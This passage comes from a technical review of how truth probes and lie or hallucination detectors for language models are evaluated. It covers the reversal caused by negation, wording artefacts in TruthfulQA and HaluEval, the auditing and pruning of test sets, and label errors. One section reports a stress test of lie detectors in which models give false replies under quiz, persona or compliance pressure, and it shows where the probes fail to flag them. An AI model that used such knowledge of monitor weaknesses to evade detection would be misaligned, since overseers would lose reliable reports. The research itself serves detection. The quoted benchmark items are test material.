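Vicidomini measured the reversal by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B each fact in all four forms. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about held-out facts. It scored 0.079 on negated ones, ranking the false statement above the true one in about 92% of true-false pairs. The sum of this direction and one fitted to negated statements scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

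The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415, which puts them about 115 degrees apart. By the formula above, a negative cosine means t_P is longer than t_G in this model. If the affirmative and negated directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times the length of t_G.

This has a consequence for methods that don't use truth labels. Vicidomini also applied his usual technique, singular value decomposition, to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. The leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The algebra suggests why. Write a and b for how far a candidate direction runs along t_G and t_P. The technique adds up squared differences, and over the two polarities these come to

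$$(a+b)^2+(a-b)^2=2a^2+2b^2$$

so the larger of the two wins, whether or not it is the one that follows truth. In a set that mixes polarities, the strongest difference within pairs may thus be the one the researcher wanted to exclude. Vicidomini ran this test on a single small model, and the shared direction that Marks and Tegmark found for number comparisons in their largest model suggests that the reversal may be weaker at larger sizes.

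### What negation costs

Besides adding a word, negation makes the sentences less natural. Hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Spain. When people use "not" in a factual statement, they are often correcting somebody, as in "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which Marks and Tegmark took from an existing collection of claims. A low score on templated negations can therefore result from unfamiliar sentences rather than a missing truth signal.

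Negation also does not always reverse the label. "Some mammals lay eggs" and "Some mammals do not lay eggs" are both true. Negation reliably reverses the label when a statement is about one named thing and has one right answer, but it makes loosely worded facts even harder to label. Bürger and colleagues' directions separated true from false statements poorly on a set about where inventors lived. "Ernesto Blanco did not live in the U.S." is true only if he never lived there, which is harder to establish than that he once lived somewhere else.

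False fillers in negated statements need to be as plausible as those in affirmative ones. If "Lyon is in Japan" is easy to reject, "Lyon is not in Japan" is just as easy to accept. A detector that combines a rough measure of which names go together with the presence of "not" would classify both correctly without encoding that Lyon is in France. Only close fillers, as in "Lyon is not in Switzerland", rule this out.

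The most serious problem is that negation adds a new feature, so a method may learn to detect "not" instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann encountered this problem in contrast-consistent search, a technique by Collin Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without truth labels. It uses pairs of a statement and its negation, and rewards the probe for outputs that are far apart and add up to 1. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence with "not" and 0 to every other sentence meets both conditions perfectly but is right only half the time. To prevent this, the method first normalizes the affirmative and negated statements separately, subtracting each group's average activation and rescaling the result.

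The precaution didn't work on LLaMA 30B. The probes met the training objective, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%, and at two of the three layers the non-linear probes still distinguished negated statements from the others. But Bürger and colleagues got an average accuracy of 85% on unseen topics with the same technique on Llama 3 8B, though results varied widely between runs.

### Reversing likelihood through the context

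A conversation can also make a false answer more likely than the true one without any negation. This matters for lie detectors, which are truth probes applied to a model's own replies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Maximilian von Klinski, Bürger and two colleagues built three sets of replies, each of which sets truth against something that usually accompanies it.

| Truth opposed to | What the model receives | True reply | False reply | Replies |
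|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, with a record of mostly wrong answers so far | "Yes" (is 11 prime?) | "No" | 200 |
| Persona's belief | the role of Nora, who privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13 but need not say so | "42 is the value ..." | "13 is the value ..." | 200 |
| Compliance | an order to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets | "(13)" | "[11]" | 400 |

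In the compliance set, some items require round brackets instead, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the label. For the quiz, the researchers checked that the model gave the false reply a higher likelihood than the true one in every pair. However, each round of the quiz states the correct answer as a "factual assessment" before the model replies, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the reply matches the prompt.

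The tested probes come from earlier work. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. One comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026). After the model has replied, the user asks "Did you lie?", and the probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
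| Affirmative and negated facts, as plain text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts, as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Chat facts plus forced wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements resist mistaking likelihood for truth, as Marks and Tegmark would predict. They can still mistake compliance with orders for truth, because their training data includes no cases where the two conflict. Only one earlier probe scored above chance on compliance with this model, and it ranked every reply in the persona set backwards.

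The last row shows the researchers' own remedy, which adds yes-or-no questions to the affirmative and negated facts. Each question comes with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer is yes. The researchers completed each question with both answers and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. The model gave the false answer, which followed the instruction, more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers. The perfect scores in this row are unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge, because they designed the training data to pass these same tests.

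Scores fall this close to 0 or 1 partly because the items in each set are so alike that a probe tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. For example, the probe trained on chat facts scored 0.000 on the persona set with Gemma 3 27B and 1.000 with Gemma 4 31B. This similarity also means that 200 replies carry much less information than 200 varied ones would.

A larger collection of 1,486 questions gives a better check on the remedy. Each question has a true reply from the ordinary assistant and a false one from a persona such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. In the original form, the true reply had the higher likelihood in 83% of pairs, and the persona's instructions alone revealed whether a reply was true. The researchers then placed both replies after the persona's instructions, which makes the false reply both expected and consistent with the instructions.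 For comparison, they also placed both after the ordinary assistant's instructions.

With Llama 3.3 70B, Cooney's probe scored 0.991 after the assistant's instructions and 0.328 after the persona's, while the new probe scored 0.978 and 0.976. The replies and their labels were the same both times, so the change in context must have caused the drop in the score of Cooney's probe. With Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.990 on all three small sets but 0.171 after the persona's instructions, which suggests that it responds to some other feature that is not opposed to truth in any of the three sets.

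## Finding and removing wording that gives away the answer

Adding "not" separates truth from likelihood only if negation is equally common in true and false statements. In TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about popular misconceptions, negation is more common in the true answers. The original version (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, each with true and false reference answers. The current version offers one true and one false answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% of these true answers start with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A classifier can use this difference to guess labels without knowing the facts.

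### Where the clues come from

Some clues come from the subject matter. If a question invites a superstitious answer, the true answer is usually a denial, such as "Nothing happens". The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the 790 true answers that Namjoo and colleagues examined and in none of the false ones. Lin and colleagues also count "No comment" and "I don't know" as truthful because neither asserts anything false, so cautious phrasing tends to count as true.

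Length can be an even stronger clue. HaluEval, a set for testing whether a program can detect false answers, pairs each correct answer with a false one that ChatGPT wrote. In its question-answering part, the correct answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2.

Language models also leave traces of style in the falsehoods they write. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. It got 39% right on the exam questions of MMLU, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, including extra wrong ones from GPT-4 Turbo, it got 41% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The added options probably account for much of the wider margin over guessing, although the two sets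 don't contain exactly the same questions.

Unbalanced fillers in templates also give away the answer. If the true statements cover only large cities but the countries in the false statements come from a list of every country, every statement that ends in "Liechtenstein" is false.

### The precedent from textual inference

Researchers had already found this problem in textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence should be right about a third of the time, because whether "A man is asleep" contradicts the first sentence depends on what the first sentence says. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues reported that such a classifier was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, a large collection of these sentence pairs. Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and they often used words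 like "nobody" when writing contradictions.

Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets as a remedy in 2020. A test's creators make small changes to its items, usually reversing the label. When the label is reversed, a classifier that relies only on the unchanged wording gives both versions the same answer and gets one wrong. Pairs of true and false statements work the same way, provided the changed words don't become a new clue.

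### Auditing a test set

A test writer can look for such clues by trying to predict the labels with methods that have little or no access to the facts, starting with the simplest.

A word-count classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a statement, often weighted so that rare words count more (TF-IDF). It finds any word that is more common in the true statements or in the false ones, such as a stray "Liechtenstein", but it ignores word order and can't use words that were absent from its training data. Sometimes word counts alone explain everything a probe appears to have found. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) predicted how strong the evidence behind medical claims was. Word counts did better than the language models' activations, and adding the activations to the word counts didn't improve the result for any of the 22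 models.

A text-embedding model turns a whole statement into a list of numbers, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier trained on these numbers can find clues in tone or phrasing that no single word carries. But the embedding model has also learned some facts, so a classifier that scores above chance could be using that knowledge rather than an artefact of the wording. A more elaborate text classifier also isn't always better at resisting misleading words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares three ways to predict what capabilities a request calls for.

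| Classifier's input | Ordinary requests | Requests with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Text embeddings (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe kept its lead, but its own accuracy fell by a third, which suggests that it had partly relied on the same wording.

Length needs a separate check because TF-IDF often rescales every text to the same total, which hides its length. Namjoo and colleagues built a classifier on six simple features of an answer, including word count and negations. It reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval, but only 0.544 without the features related to length and word variety. On MedHallu, a medical collection, word count alone scored 0.710 and all six features scored 0.821, so a length check alone would have missed part of the problem.

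One check is to test whether a classifier can pick the true answer without seeing the question. For a template, the equivalent is to remove the subject and keep only "is in France". This fragment is neither true nor false, so a score above chance must come from an imbalance in the fillers. The check is harder to interpret when the answer is a full sentence, because the sentence can be true on its own. For example, anyone can tell that watermelon seeds "pass through your digestive system" without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues' classifier chose the right TruthfulQA answer 83% of the time without the question. A trained language model may also recognize true answers, so the 83% probably combines clues in the wording with knowledge of the facts.

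A researcher can also check for wording clues by training a probe on the tested model's embedding layer, where the vectors don't yet reflect context. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used a probe on layer 11 to identify which of ten emotions a text described, with 63.6% accuracy. Accuracy was 54.5% with the same kind of probe on the embedding layer and 54.6% with word counts. Since guessing gives 10%, more than four-fifths of the layer-11 probe's advantage over chance was already available from the words. The researcher should average the embedding vectors over the whole statement, because the vector for a shared full stop contains no clues from the other words.

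**Shuffled labels.** Finally, the researcher can assign the labels at random and repeat the training. In the emotion study, accuracy fell to 10.6%. A higher score would have indicated an error in the procedure, such as choosing the best layer by its score on the test data. Repeated shuffling also shows how much scores vary by luck. When Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped the labels within TruthfulQA's pairs, the AUROC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so their result of 0.715 with the real labels is far too high to be luck. This check can't detect wording that gives away the answer, because shuffling breaks the link between wording and label as well as the link between truth and label.

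### Why a split pair can push the score below chance

All of these classifiers need training, and splitting related statements between training and test data can distort their scores. In the rotated set of Lyon, Seville, Turin and Porto, every name occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one. Suppose a word-count classifier gives a name one point for each true training statement that contains it and subtracts one for each false one. If the classifier is trained on the full set, every name's total is zero.

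Suppose the researcher holds out "Lyon is in France" for testing. The remaining statements mention Lyon only in "Lyon is in Portugal" and France only in "Seville is in France", both false. Each name therefore scores −1, and the held-out statement scores −2 although it is true. A held-out false statement scores +2 for the same reason. If the researcher tests each statement in turn this way, the AUROC is 0, even though no single name indicates whether a statement is true.

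Keeping the two Lyon statements together solves only half the problem. Lyon no longer appears in the training data, but the countries do:

| Country | True training statements | False training statements | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Portugal | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Spain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier now ranks "Lyon is in Portugal" above "Lyon is in France" and makes the same mistake for every other city. Holding out whole exchange groups, as with probes, prevents this. The classifier then assigns no points to any name in the test set, so all scores tie and the AUROC is 0.5, as it should be.

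In larger sets, each country appears many times, so the imbalance after a split is small. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a slight bias in the wrong direction can lower it. A baseline that is too low exaggerates the probe's lead. When a baseline falls well below chance, *How High Is 0.6?* drops the comparison and reports the probe's raw score.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

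TruthfulQA's older multiple-choice format paired one correct answer with four or five wrong ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) argued that two simple rules could in theory answer 79.6% of these items without seeing the question. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another. If one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. The second is to choose the odd one out.

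Turner calculated the 79.6% figure from 256 questions, where random guessing would score 22.4%. He credits Alex Cloud with pointing out a logical flaw in the original first rule, so the figure may be slightly too high. When Turner had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6%, still higher than the 60% GPT-4 scored at its release when it could see the questions.

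In response, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), two of whom had helped create the benchmark, released the current two-answer version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They chose a false answer for each question by hand and matched it to the true one in format and length where they could. They also argued that models had not exploited the old flaw much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version, which has no extra options to help them.

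This comparison is a weak test because guessing is right half the time with two options but only about a fifth of the time with five. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% on the new version. To score higher on the old one, it would have to use the rules to get more than half of the remaining questions right, so the comparison would miss any less successful use of the rules.

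The new version removes the odd-one-out clue but leaves the negations. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier, which uses six features, is right 68.9% of the time without being given the questions.

### PARALLAX: detectors against a text score

Hallucination detectors try to tell when a model has produced a falsehood, and several well-known tests of them share a weakness. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on six collections. They used twelve models, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but ran the full set of methods only on Llama 3.3 70B.

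In four of the collections, the prompt contains both the correct and the false answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as freely generated, meaning that a model writes its own answer and a person or another model then labels it. For comparison, they computed the TF-IDF similarity between the false answer and the reference answer, which requires no access to the tested model. The table gives AUROCs for this score, for Azaria and Mitchell's probe, and for Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, which uses the differences between activations at four upper layers.

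| Collection | Text similarity | Azaria and Mitchell's method | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | not given | 0.46 | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, text similarity did better than DRIFT, and DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that artefacts explain much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. This seems right for HaluEval, since Namjoo and colleagues' results with six features support the same conclusion.

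Their account of the freely generated collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, is less reliable. They state that text similarity scores near 0.5 on both, while supervised probes reach about 0.91 on HaluBench. But their results list text similarity at 0.77 on HaluBench and include no score for it on RAGTruth. They also state that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but a method based on how much activations vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78 there, and a probe called PRISM scored 0.39.

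HaluBench also overlaps with HaluEval. Namjoo and colleagues report that 10,000 of its 14,900 examples are copied from HaluEval, so the false answers are the long ones ChatGPT wrote. Namjoo and colleagues' six features score 0.971 on these examples. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 500 items were a random sample of HaluBench, about 335 came from HaluEval, and the probes' score of 0.91 could largely reflect answer length.

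Azaria and Mitchell's method scored only 0.54 on HaluEval itself, where length is just as strong a clue. That counts against this explanation, although the input format also differed because the HaluEval prompts contained both answers. Testing a length-only classifier on the same 500 items would help to show whether the explanation is right.

The RAGTruth results don't rule out a weak signal. Training uses 400 of the 500 answers, which leaves 100 for testing, about 31 of them in the smaller class. With so few test answers, an uninformative detector would get an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 about 95% of the time, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily score in the reported range. The 0.78 is too high to be explained by this kind of chance variation.

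### Is text similarity a fair baseline?

A detector in ordinary use has no reference answer, because anyone who had one could check the model's answer against it directly. *How High Is 0.6?* requires a baseline to use only information that is also in the model's input. The text-similarity score meets this condition when the prompt contains both answers, but not when the model answers freely.

The published formula also can't rank the two answers in a pair, because it compares only the false answer with the reference and so yields one number for the pair. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu had compared each answer with the reference instead, the AUROC would be close to 1 on every collection where the correct answer is the reference, since that answer's similarity would always be 1. The AUROC was 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.71 on MedHallu, so they must have computed something else.

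Hussain and Kantarcioglu also flag a method as exploiting an artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text-similarity score. Two methods can have the same AUROC and still make mistakes on different items, so this rule can't show that they use the same information. The study of clinical evidence used a better test. It added the activations to a text classifier and checked whether the classifier's predictions improved. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also shuffled the test labels for their highest scores, and every AUROC dropped to about 0.5, as it would for any detector, including those they had flagged.

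A fairer baseline is a classifier trained only on the answers, with the same split as the probe. The six-feature classifier comes close to this. It scores 0.973 on HaluEval and 0.715 on TruthfulQA, similar to the scores for text similarity. The probes score 0.73 and 0.75 on TruthfulQA, only slightly higher than the classifier gets from negation, hedging and length, although the studies used different numbers of pairs (817 for Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 790 for Namjoo and colleagues).

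### Removing the pairs that leak most

Once an audit has found a clue, the test writer can delete pairs, rewrite them or start again. Namjoo and colleagues chose deletion because it keeps the original wording, so nobody has to check the labels again. Their method, Audit-Prune, starts from the classifier that uses six features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, its number of negations, its share of hedging words such as "probably", its word count, its average word length and the variety of its words.

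For each pair i, the method calculates how strongly the pair supports the overall pattern:

$$b_i=\sum_{f}|\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar{\Delta}_f>0\}$$

Here β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f, Δ_{i,f} is the standardised difference in that feature between the true and false answers in pair i, and Δ̄_f is the average difference over the set. The last factor is 1 if the pair differs in the same direction as the set average, and 0 otherwise. Suppose true answers usually contain more negations and more words than false ones. If the true answer in one pair has one standard deviation more negations than the false answer but fewer words, only the negations count. With a weight of 0.8 for negations, b_i is 0.8.

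A script deletes the pair with the highest value, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then rechecks the deleted pairs and restores any that don't push the AUROC back over the limit. With a limit of 0.53, 476 of the 790 pairs remain, including 89 restored pairs, and the AUROC falls from 0.715 to 0.528.

An older method, AFLite, deletes the pairs that classifiers on text embeddings predict most easily. With the same number of pairs left, the six features still scored 0.603. AFLite removes pairs that are predictable for any reason, which may include factual knowledge encoded in the embeddings.

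Deleting pairs also changes what the test covers. Only 1 of 10 politics pairs and 3 of 16 nutrition pairs remained, while all 11 pairs in a category about confusions of location did. Across 14 language models, rankings on the shortened and full tests had a correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, so deleting these pairs changed the ranking slightly more than deleting random pairs usually would, though 8% of the random subsets had an even lower correlation.

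### Rewriting so that the clues mislead

Namjoo and colleagues also built a test that reverses the usual clues. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write new questions about misconceptions, each with a short, direct true answer and a longer false one that opens with a negation and contains a hedge. A classifier that has learned TruthfulQA's style should choose the false answer.

In the first batch, some of the "false" answers were true. The model had been told to start with a negation, and the easiest way is to deny the misconception. "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" fits the style required of false answers, but it is true. Namjoo and colleagues changed the instructions so that the negation had to apply to something other than the misconception, as in "Nothing rivals carrots for sharper night vision", which still asserts the myth.

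A rewrite can also change what a false statement claims while leaving it false. In one case, the statement that Napoleon was extremely short became a claim that no soldier was shorter. GPT-5.4 compared the rewritten falsehoods with plain versions and flagged 40 of the 111 pairs from the later batches for changes like this. Namjoo and colleagues kept these pairs after checking every label in the final set of 131 against written sources. However, the changed claims may be less plausible than the originals, so the rewrites may have replaced one flaw with another.

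They then trained nine classifiers on representations from language and embedding models, once with all of TruthfulQA and once with the 476 cleaned pairs. The table shows how often some of these classifiers, and the six-feature classifier, chose the true answer in the reversed pairs.

| Classifier's input | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the 476 cleaned pairs |
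|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.450 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.427 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.332 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.588 | 0.492 | 0.573 |
| Six features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Cleaning the training data statistically significantly improved five of the nine probes. None of the nine changed significantly on another 131 questions, whose answers were written without regard to style. These results are good evidence that probes trained on TruthfulQA learn its wording, because the test items were the same each time and a smaller training set alone didn't help.

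The last row shows that a classifier can still rely on style when the AUROC is near 0.5. After cleaning, the six features barely separate true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA, yet a classifier trained on the cleaned pairs still gets every reversed pair wrong. The reversed pairs differ so sharply in style that even a slight remaining preference for the old style is enough to cause these errors. Llama 3.2 3B also stayed below one half, so it may have picked up clues that the cleaning left behind.

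Cleaning a test set to stop one method from guessing the answers may also do nothing to stop another. GoldenSwag is a corrected version of HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the best ending for a text. The correction reduced how often models can find the right ending without seeing the beginning. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the endings alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. Any report of a clean test set should therefore name the classifiers that failed on it and describe how they were trained.

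### What a clean audit leaves open

A text-only baseline that scores at chance rules out only the clues it can use. For a word-count classifier, those are single words that are more common in true statements or in false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also warn that checking only part of the input can miss artefacts that appear when the parts are combined.

Word association is an artefact of this kind, and rotation doesn't remove it. With whole groups held out, a word-count classifier and a classifier that sees only the country both score 0.5 on the rotated cities. A score based on how often the city and country names occur together could still rank every pair correctly. An embedding classifier may detect some of this association, but a low score doesn't show that the tested model's activations lack it.

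True and false statements can also differ in plausibility even when their words are balanced. Suppose a script takes the true statements "Lyon is in France" and "Gold is a metal" and swaps their endings. Every word then occurs equally often in true and false statements, but "Lyon is a metal" is absurd. The set would pass a word-count audit, yet a probe that detects only absurdity could get a perfect score on it.

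## Checking the labels and what the model knows

Checking the wording of a pair doesn't show whether its labels are right. "Lyon is a twin city of Beirut" and "Lyon is a twin city of Frankfurt" use the same sentence template and are both plausible, but they are also both true. If a test labels the second one false, a truth signal that correctly identifies it as true is scored as wrong. Besides correct labels, the test needs facts that the model has learned.

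### How labels go wrong

The statement about Beirut comes from CounterFact. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reprints the record, which gives Beirut as the true answer and Manila as the false one. Lyon has several twin cities, including Birmingham, Frankfurt and Milan, so this relation breaks the rule of one correct answer per subject. A test writer who keeps it has to collect every correct answer before choosing a false one. Wiland and colleagues describe a test called KAMEL, which lets the model give up to ten answers to each question. That works for measuring how much a model has learned, but it doesn't supply a false answer for the pair.

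Cities that share a name cause similar trouble. Marks and Tegmark left out city names that occur more than once on their list. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) instead includes a true statement for every country that has a city with the shared name. But its list leaves out cities with fewer than 30,000 people, such as Paris, Texas, which has about 25,000. Its method would therefore label "The city of Paris is located in the United States" false.

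Some labels become wrong when the facts change. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back again in 2022. A script using a table from 2020 would label "The capital of Kazakhstan is Astana" false, and a model trained on newer text would be marked wrong for the right answer. The headquarters in Meng and colleagues' CounterFact records can also go out of date, because organisations move. *Benchmarking Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) describes FactBench, a collection that stores each of its 1,500 true facts with the period in which it holds. A test writer can state that period in the sentence or use only facts that don't change, such as atomic numbers.

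Vague predicates are harder to repair. No exact population makes a city "large", and whether one thing is "a type of" another can be just as unclear. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label "Shouter is a type of a communicator" true because their dictionary lists it that way, but a reader might reasonably be unsure.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a search for such items in existing fact-checking collections. Language models judged the items first, and five people then examined cases in which at least one model disagreed with the original label. The five agreed on only 52.4% of these cases. This method reduces the number of items people have to check, but it misses a wrong label when all the models agree with it, because nobody reviews that item again.

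Shortcuts for making false statements sometimes produce true ones. One collection in *Benchmarking Knowledge Graphs on the Web* makes false facts by swapping people's birthplaces and places of death, but the result is still true for anyone who died in the city where they were born. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad run a similar risk with medicines. They took each drug's uses from the first sentence of its database entry, then made false statements using diseases whose names share no word with those uses. Such a disease could still be one the drug treats, because the entry may mention other uses later, or because the same condition can have two names, such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure".

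If such errors are random, their cost is easy to estimate. Suppose a share f of the statements labelled false are really true. A signal whose real AUROC is A then gets

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)\,A+\frac{f}{2}$$

because comparing two true statements is a coin toss. With f at 0.1, even a perfect signal scores only 0.95. Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm, because a probe can learn the pattern. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that rough rules for deciding whether a model's answer is correct can create an apparent probe signal where there is none, and that checks on whether the probe transfers don't expose it.

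### The knowledge check

A researcher can test whether a model has learned a fact by giving it the sentence without its ending. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) prints a suitable CounterFact record, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the true ending "French" and the false ending "English". The researcher counts the fact as known if the model continues with "French" and as unknown otherwise, then scores the truth signal separately for known and unknown facts.

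Vicidomini had Qwen2.5-1.5B continue each of 200 CounterFact prompts for up to eight tokens, taking the most probable token each time. He counted a fact as known if the continuation began with the true filler or contained it after a space, ignoring capitalization. By this rule, the model completed 64 prompts correctly, or 32%, with a sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way.

He calls this a lower bound, since a model may have learned a fact and still continue the sentence differently. *Inside-Out* (2025) offers evidence that this is common. It measures a model's knowledge of a question as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. The answers are ranked once using the model's output probabilities and once using its internal computations. Measured knowledge was consistently higher with the internal ranking, by an average of 40% in relative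 terms. For some questions the internal ranking was perfect, yet the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

The completion rule can also credit a model with facts it doesn't know. "English, but she also spoke French" gives the wrong mother tongue for Danielle Darrieux but passes because it contains "French". Even a plain "French" may be a guess from her name, or the model's usual answer to questions about mother tongues. The same CounterFact record has ten prompts about other people who share the answer, among them Montesquieu and François Bayrou, and a model that always answered "French" would pass all ten. Running the prompt with speakers of other languages would reveal such a default answer.

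A researcher can instead have the model rank a fixed list of answers. In Wiland and colleagues' example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" ranks first with a log-likelihood of −6.2, compared with −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The result doesn't depend on how the model phrases its answer, but a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Servedio and colleagues use a looser check of this kind, dropping facts whose true version ranks too low by perplexity.

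*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a more direct check of whether a model can recognise a particular email as spam. The researchers show the model a few labelled examples and compare its scores for the two possible answers. An email passes if the correct answer scores higher by any margin. They acknowledge that this is permissive, because it admits emails on which the model is almost undecided. They suggest that a probe might make a better filter, but in a test of truth probes that would be circular, because the filter would keep the facts that probes already handle well.

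### Comparing known and unknown facts

Vicidomini compared CounterFact with the 45 familiar facts from his earlier test, which Qwen2.5-1.5B reliably completes. The table gives AUROCs for his single direction and for a full linear probe.

| Material | Pairs | Single direction | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

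He attributes the drop from 0.938 to 0.792 largely to what the model knows. He argues that when a model has learned a fact, a single direction captures most of the information about its truth. The result fits this explanation, but the two sets also differ in other ways. The familiar pairs cover capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies, while CounterFact has about 34 relations and many obscure subjects. A single direction may fit such varied material less well even when the model has learned the facts. Variety matters in the mixed set, where the single direction falls to 0.638 but the full probe, which can combine several directions, stays at 0.841.

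A rough calculation also suggests that the direction carries some signal even on facts the model fails to complete correctly. Suppose the direction's AUROC is 0.938 on the 32% of CounterFact facts that the model completes correctly. If the overall AUROC of 0.792 were a weighted average of the two groups, the AUROC on the remaining facts would be about 0.72. The real AUROC also compares statements across groups, so 0.72 is only approximate, but it is well above chance. Either the model has learned many facts that it fails to complete, or the direction partly follows something else, such as how closely the two names are associated.

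A researcher could isolate the effect of knowledge by splitting the CounterFact pairs into known and unknown within each relation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* does something similar with an artificial task. A text describes an ant's moves on a grid, and a statement then gives the ant's final position. The false positions are the true ones from other items, as in a rotation, and a control given only the statement scored exactly 0.500. The subject and wording stay the same, while path length determines whether the model can work out the answer. A probe scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on long ones, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for a score based on the model's answer. Because the task requires calculation, the result may not carry over to remembered facts.

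### How the filter can bias the test

Keeping only the facts a model knows brings back the confound between truth and likelihood. If "French" is the model's most probable continuation of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", then "French" is necessarily more probable than "English". A detector that follows likelihood will therefore get nearly every known pair right, and the filter has removed the pairs that could have shown that it doesn't track truth. Negated statements bring such pairs back. The researcher can check knowledge with the affirmative prompt, then test the detector on both the completed statement and its negation.

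The filter also favours facts about famous people and places, and the facts it keeps differ from model to model. Researchers comparing several models can use only the facts that every model completes correctly, but then the weakest model largely determines which facts remain.

For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues selected questions in the opposite direction, testing them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 without testing them first. The filtering puts that model at a disadvantage against models that make different mistakes, so they also report results for the two groups separately.

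A separate group of unknown facts is also useful for checking whether a probe confidently classifies statements about facts the model has never encountered. Such a probe would make a poor lie detector, and a test restricted to known facts can't reveal this.

### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a third label, "neither", alongside true and false. It applies to statements for which a model's knowledge supports neither the claim nor its negation strongly enough. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would get the label "neither" for a model that had never encountered Bissau.

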